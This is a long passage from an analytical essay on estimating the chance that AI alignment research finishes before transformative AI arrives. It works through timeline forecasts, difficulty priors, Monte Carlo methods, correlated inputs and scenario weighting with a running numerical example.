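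Track records can help set the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This supports giving superforecasters less weight than their record in geopolitics would suggest. However, 18 months is a short test period, and testing forecasts during unusually fast progress favours anyone who habitually predicts early dates.

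A combined distribution should usually be wider than any one expert's, because it includes the chance that the other experts are right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that the June survey later returned to. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same holds for arrival dates, the combined distribution has twice the variance of a typical expert's, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large.

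### Why the median date is the wrong input

A single curve can have several "expected" dates that are years apart. On the fitted Metaculus curve, the most likely arrival date is around March 2027, the median is November 2030 and the mean is in spring 2037. The same difference confused readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Its introduction now explains that 2027 was the most likely year when the scenario came out, and that the forecasters' medians were later.

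Using the median in place of the whole distribution would be harmless only in special cases. With human effort alone, the running example's chance of finishing rises fairly steadily until it reaches 100%. Counted from December 2026, the median of the fitted curve is 4.2 years away, which gives a 13% chance of finishing. Averaging over the whole curve gives 25%, because the small chance of a very late arrival adds a lot of research time. (With the four dates in the table it would be 22%, since they cut off the latest arrivals.)

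For someone who expects a long wait, using a single date instead makes the chance of finishing look too high. *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a forum post, uses an illustrative forecast with a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30. A deadline of exactly 30 years would give the running example's field a 95% chance of finishing. With a lognormal curve fitted to the two quantiles, the chance is 82%, so the chance of failure is 18% instead of 5%. About 60% of that chance of failure comes from the earliest fifth of the distribution, in which transformative AI arrives within 19 years. Arrivals after 30 years can't offset this, because they can raise the chance of finishing only from 95% to at most 100%.

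The post reaches a similar conclusion by planning backwards. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of 2051. Finishing at the median would leave a 50% chance of being too late, so the post takes 2036 as the deadline. It subtracts five years for turning an idea on a whiteboard into a working solution, then halves the remaining ten because projects overrun. A 30-year median thus leads to a five-year plan with a target of 2026.

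Choosing the 10% date is cautious, and the post says its numbers are only for demonstration. It also says that a solution written in 2026 would probably need a lot of adapting before anyone could rely on it in 2050. But the calculation should also include the five years for putting a solution into practice. If applying the research takes *L* years, only the work done by *T* − *L* helps, so we should use *N*(*T* − *L*) instead of *N*(*T*). If *L* is five, the running example's chance of finishing falls to zero for arrival in two or five years, and from 31% to 15% for arrival in ten.

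### How quickly forecasts go out of date

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

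In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November forecasts came less than three months later, with an estimate that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the original scenario.

Wiblin (2026) describes the same trouble in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He was making a video to explain why experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion reversed as he was finishing the research.

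In the running example, moving every arrival date two years earlier or later changes the chance of finishing by about six percentage points in most cases, though moving the two-year date earlier leaves no time. An estimate of whether alignment research will finish in time should therefore include the date of its timeline forecast. Two people who agree about everything else could get noticeably different answers if one uses a forecast from August 2026 and the other uses one from November.

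## Calculating the chance of finishing in time

A quicker method, which leaves out researcher-years, is to guess when researchers will solve alignment, look up a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and calculate the chance that the first date comes before the second. One group did this in 2022 using a public forecast, and the problems with its answer are a good reason to do the longer calculation.

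### One date against another

At a summer meeting in London on the future of AI safety, fourteen people drew their timelines for general AI on a whiteboard, then tried to draw timelines for solving alignment. Very few had ever estimated when alignment would be solved. The dates they gave ended at 2037, then fifteen years away. That could mean 2037 was the latest date anyone gave, but the group used it as the median.

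The group turned the solution date into a normal distribution centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then drew random solution dates from this distribution and random arrival dates from Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. The group said the distribution was only for illustration and might be optimistic.

The curve puts about 7% of its probability before 2022, although nobody had solved alignment by then. It also puts only a 1 in 740 chance on the work lasting beyond the start of 2067. If alignment were still unsolved at that point, the curve would imply an average further wait of less than three years, which is oddly short after such a long failure. The curve also doesn't depend on effort, so it would still be centred on 2037 if funders doubled the size of the field or if every alignment researcher resigned.

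The 58.73% doesn't fit the forecast the group named, either. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033? (2022)*, a blog post, reported in April 2022 that the date for weakly general AI had moved from 2033 to 2029. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median of 2028 at the end of October, six weeks after the group published its estimate. With that median, AI arrives by 2028 in half of cases, and the normal curve gives at most about a 20% chance that a solution exists by then. Even if AI never arrived in the other half, the solution would come first only about 60% of the time, so a real forecast should give much less. Hadshar's median for the more demanding general AI is 2040, and a fixed arrival date of 2040 would give 62%, so the group may have used that forecast by mistake.

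We can redo the calculation from the end of 2026. The curve puts 15.9% of its probability before then, which we remove because alignment is still unsolved, and 21.2% before the end of 2028. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the chance of a solution in time is

(0.212 − 0.159) / (1 − 0.159) = 6%

The chance still depends on which event sets the deadline. In the July 2026 forecasts on Metaculus, the median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, which gives a 2% chance of a solution in time. The same page has a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding the two gives a deadline in early 2030 and a 10% chance, although adding medians gives only a rough estimate of the median date for superintelligence.

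People who forecast the outcome directly have been more pessimistic. In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave the control problem a 10% chance of being solved in time. Their median date for the first general AI was then 2037, the same year as the group's solution date. If the probability curves for the two dates were roughly symmetrical and had the same median, the chance would be about 50%, so the forecasters must have expected a solution much later than 2037 or doubted that experts would agree on one. John Wentworth's estimate was closer to the group's. According to The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), he thought in January 2023 that we could align AI in 10 to 15 years, with better than even odds.

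### The running example

An effort-based calculation replaces the solution date with a required amount of work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) uses a model of this kind, with one lognormal distribution for the research spending needed to make general AI safe and another for the date general AI arrives. In the running example, the required work *D* is log-uniform from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years, and only human effort counts towards *N*.

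After two years, cumulative effort is about 7,500 researcher-years, and the chance that this is enough is ln(7,500/5,000) / ln 1,000, or about 6%. Transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving on that date, so this date adds 40% × 6%, or 2.4 percentage points, to the overall chance of finishing in time. The same calculation gives the contribution from each of the other dates.

| Arrival | Probability | Cumulative effort | Chance of finishing by then | Percentage points added | Share of all successes |
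|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 7,500 | 6% | 2.4 | 12% |
| 5 years | 30% | 14,200 | 15% | 4.5 | 23% |
| 10 years | 20% | 42,300 | 31% | 6.2 | 32% |
| 20 years | 10% | 389,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 33% |

The total chance of finishing in time is 19%. Almost two thirds of that comes from the two later dates, which together have only a 30% probability. The 20-year date contributes nearly three times as much as the two-year date, although it is only a quarter as likely.

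We can check the total quickly by multiplying the yearly rise in the chance of finishing by the average wait for transformative AI. In this example, that is about 3.1 percentage points a year times 6.3 years, which gives between 19% and 20%. This shortcut works only for arrival dates within about 31 years, while the chance is still rising in almost a straight line.

We can also add up the successes by difficulty instead of by date:

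- *D* is below 7,500 with a probability of 6%, and the research then finishes whichever date comes up.
- *D* is between 7,500 and 14,200 with a probability of 9%, and the research finishes unless AI arrives in two years, so it succeeds 60% of the time.
- *D* is between 14,200 and 42,300 with a probability of 16%, and the research needs one of the two later dates, which gives 30%.
- *D* is between 42,300 and 389,000 with a probability of 32%, and only the 20-year date is late enough, which gives 10%.

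The remaining 37% of the probability is on values of *D* above 389,000, where the research never finishes in time. The total chance of finishing in time is again 19%, and nearly 60% of it comes from values of *D* below 14,200. So the successes in this example are mostly cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, though a late arrival of transformative AI also helps.

The 2022 normal curve, updated to the end of 2026, gives chances of 6%, 18%, 41% and 81% for the same four dates, and 24% overall. It matches the effort-based figures at two years by coincidence, and gives a much higher chance at twenty years because of its thin tail.

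### Adding the two point masses

The 19% estimate assumes that alignment needs a finite amount of dedicated work. Cotton-Barratt set out his 2014 model in the post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, and a reader tested this assumption by asking how long you should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chance of success if the problem is solvable, and that you should multiply this by the chance that it is solvable.

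With the illustrative 15% for alignment by default and 10% for impossibility, the other 75% gets the result we have just calculated:

15% + 75% × 19.4% = 29.5%

So the running example's baseline is about 30%, and half of that comes from alignment by default. The successes are now spread much more evenly over the arrival dates, with 26% from arrival in two years, 27% from five, 26% from ten and 21% from twenty. Alignment by default doesn't need time, so it adds most at the most probable arrival dates.

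With unlimited time, the chance of success would be 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a similar gap without giving numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that we won't have that time on the current trajectory. Someone who agrees with both claims should have a difficulty prior that eventually passes 50% and a final estimate well below 50%.

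### The general formula

Real forecasts spread their probability over every possible date instead of four. The sum then becomes an integral:

P = ∫ *p*(*t*) · *F*(*N*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of arrival at time *t*, so *p*(*t*) d*t* is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a very short interval around *t*. *F*(*N*(*t*)) is the chance that the work done by time *t* is enough. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses the same integral in a model for funders, but replaces *N* with a broader measure of how well prepared people are. To include the point masses, we replace *F* with *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀ − *p*∞) × *F*.

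A spreadsheet can do the integral by splitting the future into months and adding up the results. With the curve fitted to Metaculus's general AI forecast, the chance of finishing in time is 25% from human effort alone and 34% with the point masses added.

The probabilities of arrival have to add up to 100%. Some forecasts leave a few per cent for AI that never arrives, or arrives too late to matter. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt left out arrivals more than about 70 years away because current work is probably less important then. That makes sense when deciding what to work on now, but in this integral it removes the cases where researchers have the most time. We should therefore describe the result as the chance of finishing given arrival within about 70 years.

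*F* doesn't have to come from a log-uniform prior. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to general AI, makes the chance of alignment depend directly on research time. The chance rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and approaches certainty if developers wait forever. A simple curve with this shape is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate of learning. If we choose *λ* to match the running example's 31% after ten years, the chance is 7% after two years and 52% after twenty, and the overall result is still 19%. The two curves differ most at twenty years, which has only a 10% probability. But a curve that approaches certainty leaves out the possibility that alignment can't be achieved, and a curve based on time has the same weakness as the 2037 date.

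### A recipe for messier inputs

The integral becomes awkward when several inputs are uncertain at once, such as the growth rate of the field, the value of AI labour and the serial time. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids the difficulty by imagining thousands of possible futures and counting the ones in which research finishes. One run goes like this:

1. Draw an arrival date *T* from the timeline distribution.
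2. Draw a number between 0 and 100. Up to 15, alignment happens by default, so count a success and stop. Above 90, it is impossible, so count a failure and stop.
3. Otherwise, draw a required effort *D*. For the running example, draw *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and set *D* = 5,000 × 1,000^*u*.
4. Draw any other uncertain inputs, such as the growth rate and the conversion rate for AI labour, and use them to calculate *N*(*T*).
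5. Count a success if *D* ≤ *N*(*T*) and every other condition holds, such as enough serial time.

The estimate is the share of 10,000 such runs that succeed. For example, if a run draws an arrival in ten years and a *u* of 0.3, *D* is about 39,700. The field will have done 42,300 researcher-years of work by then, so the run succeeds. With a *u* of 0.5, *D* would be 158,000 and the run would fail.

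It is best to start with a version that has a known answer, such as the running example, whose inputs should give about 30%. If they don't, the code has a mistake. An estimate from 10,000 runs will typically be off by about half a percentage point, so the decimals in a figure like 58.73% would be meaningless even if the inputs were perfect.

In a more complicated case, suppose 100,000 AI labour-years go into alignment just before transformative AI arrives, whatever the date, and the conversion rate is equally likely to be 1, 1/10 or 1/100. If we leave out the point masses, the chance of finishing rises from 19% to 32%. The simulation has to draw a new conversion rate in each run, because using the average rate of 0.37 every time would overstate the chance of finishing, at 37%.

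### Mistakes in the calculation

Several mistakes are easy to make because each replaces a distribution or a total with something that looks similar. The table shows how each one changes the running example's 19%, before we add the point masses.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct method | 19% |
| Use the average *D* (723,000) as if it were certain | 0% |
| Use the median *D* (158,000) as if it were certain | 10% |
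| Use the average cumulative effort (54,600) for every arrival date | 35% |
| Compare *D* with future work only | 15% |
| Start the range for *D* at 500 and forget to remove the part below 5,000 | 40% |

Using a single value for *D* turns every arrival date into a certain success or a certain failure. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post, mainly discusses how this exaggerates the value of extra work. Suppose the field is on course for 42,300 researcher-years and someone's best guess for *D* is 50,000. A final push to 50,000 then seems to turn failure into success. With the running example's prior, the push raises the chance of success by ln(50,000/42,300) / ln 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. The post recommends a "moderate fatalism" about such problems, in which you accept that your work probably won't decide the outcome and do it anyway because a small chance that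 it will is worth so much.

The average cumulative effort is also misleading, because more than 70% of the 54,600 comes from the 20-year date, when the field is very large. Using the average overstates the work researchers could do in the two-year case by a factor of seven.

**Total and remaining effort.** Both sides of the inequality have to count from the same starting point. An expert who says that alignment needs another 50,000 researcher-years means remaining effort, so in the running example *D* is 55,000. Comparing a total *D* with future work only, as in the table, ignores the 5,000 researcher-years already done. This mistake lowers the two-year chance from 6% to zero but hardly changes the 20-year chance. Keeping values of *D* that past failure has ruled out raises the two-year chance to 29%. The 2022 normal curve had a milder version of this second mistake, because it put 7% of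 its probability before 2022.

**AI labour.** People can accidentally count AI labour twice, because it can enter through *D* as well as *N*. The more optimistic figure in *How hard a problem is alignment*, that the job is 20% done, leaves out detailed work that AI systems might take over. Using that figure already assigns the work to AI, so adding the same AI labour to *N* would count it again. Double counting can also happen with a productivity figure. The 80% boost from AI assistance discussed earlier raises the running example's two-year chance from 6% to 9%. Adding the AI's contribution again as separate labour-years would give 12%.

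**Success and safety.** A finished method only helps if the people building transformative AI use it. Cook and Corlouer separate research success from safety by letting funders buy both research and influence over developers. Research determines whether people could make general AI go well if they had complete control over the system, while influence can come through personal contacts or government policy, for example. To add a rough version of this to the running example, suppose there is a 60% chance that developers would adopt a solution, a figure made up for illustration. Alignment by default doesn't depend on adoption, so its 15% stays the same, while the 14.5% from dedicated research falls to 8.7%. The chance that transformative AI is aligned is then about 24% instead of 30%.

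The 2022 group allowed for something similar by assuming a 90% chance that a solution would lead to human flourishing. It then calculated a risk of doom by taking the average estimate of 24 people, 28.73%, and reducing it by the chance of having a working solution. For arrival in 2037, that chance is 50% × 90%, or 45%, so the risk falls to about 16%. But as the group noted, many estimates of doom already assume that people will do safety research. Reducing them again for the same research makes the risk look too low.

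For risks that build up over time, Gan uses a cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. If safety research halves the hazard, the probability falls to 50%, whereas halving the probability itself would give 37.5%.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even when each average is correct. In an example from *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a coin flip decides which of two puzzles you get. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is very easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, so multiplying them values an hour's work at $250. (The post's own figures are ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The hour is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes with the puzzle you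 almost certainly can't solve. The calculations in the running example go wrong in a similar way if *D* and *T* aren't independent.

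## When difficulty and arrival date depend on each other

The running example uses one difficulty prior for all four arrival dates, so the chance that alignment needs more than 500,000 researcher-years is one in three whether transformative AI arrives in two years or in twenty. Using the same prior for every date is right only if *D* and *T* are independent.

Difficulty and date are probably linked. Transformative AI in 2028 would almost certainly come from something like today's language models. If it still hadn't arrived by 2045, the current approach must have run into trouble, and the same trouble might have slowed alignment research. To allow for this, we can give each date its own prior:

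P(*D* ≤ *N*(*T*)) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *F*ₜ(*N*(*t*))

Here *F*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that *D* is at most *x* if transformative AI arrives at time *t*. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but a forecaster now has to decide how *F*ₜ(*x*) changes with *t*, and people disagree even about whether it rises or falls.

### Three links between the inputs

Two quantities can be statistically dependent without either affecting the other if they share a cause. Heavy snow would slow down the woman clearing her aunt's house and also delay the buyer, so if she heard only that the buyer was running late, she should expect a longer job. Difficulty and arrival date could also share causes, and multiplying separate distributions for them leaves out the resulting dependence.

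The date also determines how much research people have time to do. The formula already includes this link through *N*(*t*), so it is not a reason to change *F*ₜ. Someone who thinks a later date is safer only because the field will have done more work can keep a single prior. The growth rate might need to change, though, because people may react to a short deadline. If the prospect of AI in five years made the running example's field grow by 40% a year instead of 25%, cumulative effort would reach 18,000 researcher-years instead of 14,200, and the chance of finishing by then would rise from 15% to 19%.

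Safety work and policy can also change the date. Bostrom (2026) treats the timing of superintelligence as a choice that depends partly on how fast safety research is progressing. Cook and Corlouer leave this link out of their model for funders and list this as a limitation. They doubt that funders can do much to delay an early arrival, but are less sure that this holds for a late one. Spending on safety could also make transformative AI arrive sooner, by drawing attention to AI and attracting investment in capabilities.

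### Whether harder goes with earlier or later

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a reason to expect alignment to be harder if transformative AI arrives later, in a comment on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025). He was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had estimated how much alignment work AI systems might do before more capable ones replaced them. Lifland argued that if extra research effort yields little in capabilities, it probably yields little in safety too. AI would then improve slowly, and alignment would take more work.

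Greenblatt mostly agreed, and suggested a possible common cause. Researchers may be unable to learn much about how large systems behave from small experiments and theory, and may have no easy way around this. That would slow both fields. He also gave an argument for the opposite link. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could find largely from first principles. AI could then become very capable very suddenly, and he thought alignment would be harder in such worlds.

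Both of them were talking about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human level, not the calendar date. AI could reach human level soon and then stall for years, or progress could be slow until 2045 and then speed up sharply when AI systems began to improve themselves. Lifland's argument also applies to the calendar date if research has been difficult all along. The argument about a simple core applies less well, because someone could discover the core in 2045 as easily as in 2028. Today's systems also needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is some evidence against a simple core.

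Another reason to expect alignment to be harder if transformative AI arrives later is that AI that arrives soon will resemble current systems. McAleese notes that experiments on current methods are more likely to be relevant if AI arrives soon. Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if general AI came in 2050. That is equivalent to losing between 4% and 15% of the remaining useful research each year for 28 years.

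*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note, adds that the current approach might be unusually safe as well as familiar. Language models learn from human writing, so they gain a deep understanding of human values before developers train them to act on it. An AI that learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would start without that understanding. The note still concludes that the overall risk is probably lower if AI arrives later, because society will have more knowledge and resources and takeoff will probably be slower. Most of those advantages belong in *N*(*t*) or in AI labour, so a later AI could still need more work to align.

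McAleese also mentions that waiting could reduce *D* itself, since more capable models may follow instructions better and be more robust. That improvement would come from capabilities research, so it resembles alignment by default. It is hard to say which of these effects is largest. The argument from familiar technology seems the strongest if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, because researchers can already study systems closely related to the one they will have to align.

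### Four possible worlds

A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 15 years, and *D* is equally likely to be 10,000 or 100,000. On the running example's projection, the field will have done 14,200 researcher-years of work after 5 years and 128,000 after 15.

| | *D* is 10,000 | *D* is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 5 years, effort 14,200 | Finished | Not finished |
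| Arrival in 15 years, effort 128,000 | Finished | Finished |

If *D* and *T* are independent, each of the four worlds has a 25% chance, and research finishes in three of them, so the chance of finishing is 75%. If a hard problem always goes with a late arrival, the only possible worlds are an easy problem with 5 years to solve it and a hard one with 15. Research finishes in both, so the chance is 100%. If a hard problem always goes with an early arrival, research finishes only in the world with an easy problem and a late arrival, so the chance is 50%.

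If alignment were five times harder, *D* would be 50,000 or 500,000, and research would finish in time only if *D* were 50,000 and AI arrived late.

| How *D* and *T* are related | *D* is 10,000 or 100,000 | *D* is 50,000 or 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | 25% |
| Hard goes with late | 100% | 0% |
| Hard goes with early | 50% | 50% |

Every row uses the same two equally likely values for *D* and the same two for *T*. Only the pairing differs, and it changes the answer by as much as 50 percentage points.

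Assuming that harder alignment problems tend to come with later arrival dates makes both optimists and pessimists more confident, as Lifland had predicted in his exchange with Greenblatt. Greenblatt accepted that his analysis had left out the correlation but didn't see why it should push his probabilities towards the extremes. Lifland explained that a slow takeoff is good news and a hard problem is bad news, so they partly cancel if they come together. More of the probability then falls on worlds of middling difficulty, and people become more confident of whichever outcome they expect in those worlds. Lifland thought this explanation was "glossing a bit" but probably right.

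It is exactly right if *D* and *N*(*T*) both have lognormal distributions and their logarithms together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let *m* be the average of ln *N*(*T*) minus the average of ln *D*, let σ_N and σ_D be the standard deviations of the two logarithms, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The chance of finishing is then

P = Φ( *m* / √(σ_D² + σ_N² − 2ρσ_Dσ_N) )

A positive ρ means that alignment tends to be harder when transformative AI arrives later. It shrinks the square root, which moves the chance further from 50%, whether it started above or below. Suppose the median *D* is 158,000, the median cumulative effort at arrival is 20,000, σ_D is 2 and σ_N is 1. The chance is 18% if ρ is 0, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 22% if ρ is −0.5. If the two medians were equal, the chance would be 50% for any ρ.

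The pairing also makes no difference when the date doesn't affect success. If *D* is either 10,000 or 500,000, research finishes before both arrival dates in the easy case and before neither in the hard case, so the chance is 50% in all three rows.

In the full running example, suppose we match the easiest 40% of the difficulty prior with arrival in two years, the next 30% with arrival in five, and so on. The chance of finishing falls from 19% to 6%, because the later dates, which allow the most work, are now paired with problems too hard to solve even with that much work. Reversing the order raises the chance to 30%. Adding the two point masses, and assuming they don't depend on the date, gives a range of 19% to 38% around the baseline of 30%. Nobody should expect a perfect match in either direction. If the matching held in half of cases and *D* and *T* were unrelated in the rest, the chance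 without the point masses would be 13% for the first order and 25% for the reverse.

So a pessimist has reason to hope that alignment is hardest in the worlds where transformative AI arrives early. Research probably wouldn't finish in time in those worlds anyway, and if the hardest problems fall there, the worlds with more time have easier ones.

Research becoming obsolete can also change the result in the four-world example. Suppose the late AI uses a new approach that appears in year 10 and makes all earlier alignment work useless. The field loses 42,300 researcher-years and has about 86,000 useful ones by year 15, too few for the case that requires 100,000. If difficulty and arrival date are otherwise independent, the chance of finishing falls from 75% to 50%.

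Deliberate delay has the opposite effect. Suppose AI will arrive in 5 years unless governments intervene, and *D* is 10,000 or 100,000. Without a delay, the chance of finishing is 50%. If there is a 30% chance that governments would respond to a hard problem by delaying AI for ten years, the chance rises to 65%. Governments can respond this way only if they can tell that the problem is hard in time to act.

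### Risk estimates for each arrival date

Forecasters sometimes state the risk separately for each arrival date. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), Lifland (posting as elifland) asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if general AI arrived in each of five periods. He gave his own estimates, along with a rough forecast of when general AI would arrive.

| Arrival of general AI | Lifland's probability for the period | Risk if it arrives then |
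|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 50.45%, close to the 50% he started from. Other respondents' estimates of risk depended much more on arrival date. Greenblatt's fell from 73% for arrival before 2025 to 28% for arrival after 2060, and Kokotajlo's fell from 95% to 50%. At least one person's rose over the same range, from 28% to 63%.

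Estimates like these can't show whether alignment gets easier or harder with time, because each one combines the difficulty with how much work people will have done. In the running example, the chance of not finishing falls from 94% for arrival in two years to 37% for arrival in twenty, even though the difficulty prior is the same at both dates. Lifland's figures also reflect politics. He thought later arrival would probably bring more accidents that serve as warnings, but he worried that the companies leading the race by then might not care about alignment at all.

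Two people can give the same risks for different reasons. Suppose both say there is a 50% chance of finishing whether AI arrives in 5 years or in 15. The first thinks *D* is 10,000 or 500,000 researcher-years on either date, so the extra ten years don't help. The second thinks AI arriving in year 5 would need 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, while the unfamiliar AI arriving in year 15 would need 100,000 or a million. If developers could build the early AI in year 5 but held it back until year 15, the first person would still give a 50% chance. The second would give 100%, because the 128,000 researcher-years done by then would be enough under either of their estimates for the early AI. A list of risks by date therefore shows how the risk changes if we learn that AI will arrive late, but not how it changes if developers delay the same AI.

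Such a list should go straight into the weighted average, because combining it with a projection of *N*(*t*) would count the extra research time twice.

### Links between one person's answers

Dependence can also come from the forecasters. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by combining uncertain probabilities for several steps. The method assumed answers for different steps were independent, so it could pair one person's answer for the first step with another person's answer for the second.

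A participant in a later discussion tried keeping each person's answers together. The geometric mean of the results rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. One explanation is that some people are generally more optimistic or pessimistic than others, so those who give a high probability for one step tend to give high ones for the others. The participant thought an error of this size was tolerable when the inputs were uncertain by factors of ten, which seems fair for that essay. The error would matter more to someone deciding between 15% and 30%.

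The same thing can happen when we combine several people's views on alignment. Suppose a pessimist is sure that *D* is 100,000 and AI will arrive in 5 years, while an optimist is sure that *D* is 10,000 and AI will arrive in 15. The pessimist gives a 0% chance of finishing and the optimist 100%, for an average of 50%. If we instead average their difficulty priors and their timelines separately, then do the calculation, we get 75%. The extra 25 points come from a world that neither of them believes in, with a hard problem and plenty of time. It is better for each forecaster to do the whole calculation before anyone takes an average.

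### Building whole scenarios

Hardly anyone can state a correlation between *D* and *T* with confidence. It is easier to describe two or three complete futures and estimate the chance of finishing in each.

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, describes how much could change between an early and a late arrival. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading AI companies and technology would be much the same as now. By 2035 a financial crash could have removed today's leading companies, China could be ahead in chips, and high unemployment could have changed what the public wants from AI policy. The core technology could also be new, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. People who had warned about AI risk might also have lost credibility, which would affect how many researchers the field could attract.

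Each scenario should start from causes, such as which technology leads to transformative AI and how much progress research effort produces. The forecaster then chooses an arrival date, a difficulty prior and a level of effort that fit those causes. AI labour, serial time and the two point masses can also differ between scenarios. Finally, the forecaster gives the scenarios weights that add up to 100% and takes the weighted average of the results.

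In this made-up example, *D* is log-uniform from 5,000 to the maximum shown.

| Scenario | Weight | Arrival | Maximum *D* | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough to build it | 50% | 5 years | 500,000 | 23% |
| Someone finds a simple core of intelligence | 15% | 5 years | 50 million | 11% |
| All AI research turns out to be slow | 35% | 15 years | 50 million | 35% |

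The weighted average is 25%. Merging the difficulty priors into one distribution and the dates into another, then multiplying as if they were independent, would have given 30%. That figure is too optimistic because it assigns a 17.5% probability to the easier prior occurring with the late date, a pairing that is in none of the scenarios.

The scenario weights also have to match the timeline distribution. The weights here put 65% on arrival in about 5 years and 35% on arrival in about 15, so a forecaster with different timelines would need different weights. A few scenarios will miss some possibilities. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is, so it helps to set the weights before filling in the details.

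*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* uses this method to estimate how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Its two authors made separate estimates for full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date they multiplied four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, each conditional on the earlier outcomes having been good. On a scale where 1 is best, one author got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035.

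Their estimates differ by about a factor of four, but both rate the middle date highest. One reason is that some dangers fall as the date gets later while others rise. The first author estimated that the risk of a coup in a dominant United States would fall from about 22% at the earliest date to 7% at the latest, while the chance of Chinese dominance would rise from 10% to 50%. Separate scenarios can capture a pattern that rises and then falls, whereas a single correlation between date and outcome can't.

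Using scenarios also affects how much a new timeline forecast should change the estimate. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is evidence that today's methods are enough. Suppose our forecaster responds by moving 10 percentage points of weight from the slow-research scenario to the first one. The chance of finishing falls by only about one point, because the earlier date comes with an easier problem. In the independent version, moving the same 10 points to the earlier date would lower the chance by nearly four points.

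## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

Anyone who doubts an input can replace it and see how much the answer changes. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time in the running example. These calculations leave out the two point masses, so the baseline is 19%.

| Change to the running example | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| No change (*D* is at most 1,000 times the effort done so far) | 19% |
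| *D* is at most 10 times the effort done so far | 49% |
| *D* is at most 1 million times the effort done so far | 10% |
| Pareto prior with an α of 1 | 60% |
| Pareto prior with an α of 0.3 | 29% |
| Pareto prior with an α of 0.1 | 12% |
| The field grows 50% a year | 29% |
| Every arrival date is twice as far off | 37% |
| Ten times the annual research effort | 45% |

Increasing the annual effort tenfold, from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 starting tomorrow, adds 26 percentage points to the estimated chance that alignment research finishes in time. Lowering the upper limit on *D* from 1,000 to 10 times the effort so far adds 30 points, and changing to a Pareto prior with an α of 1 adds 41. The last two changes only require the forecaster to take a different view of how hard alignment could be, with no extra research.

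Existing data don't show which view is right. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* finds no obvious way to derive α from first principles and suggests estimating it from problems people have solved, but estimates of α still range from 0.09 to 1.

### Where the probability goes

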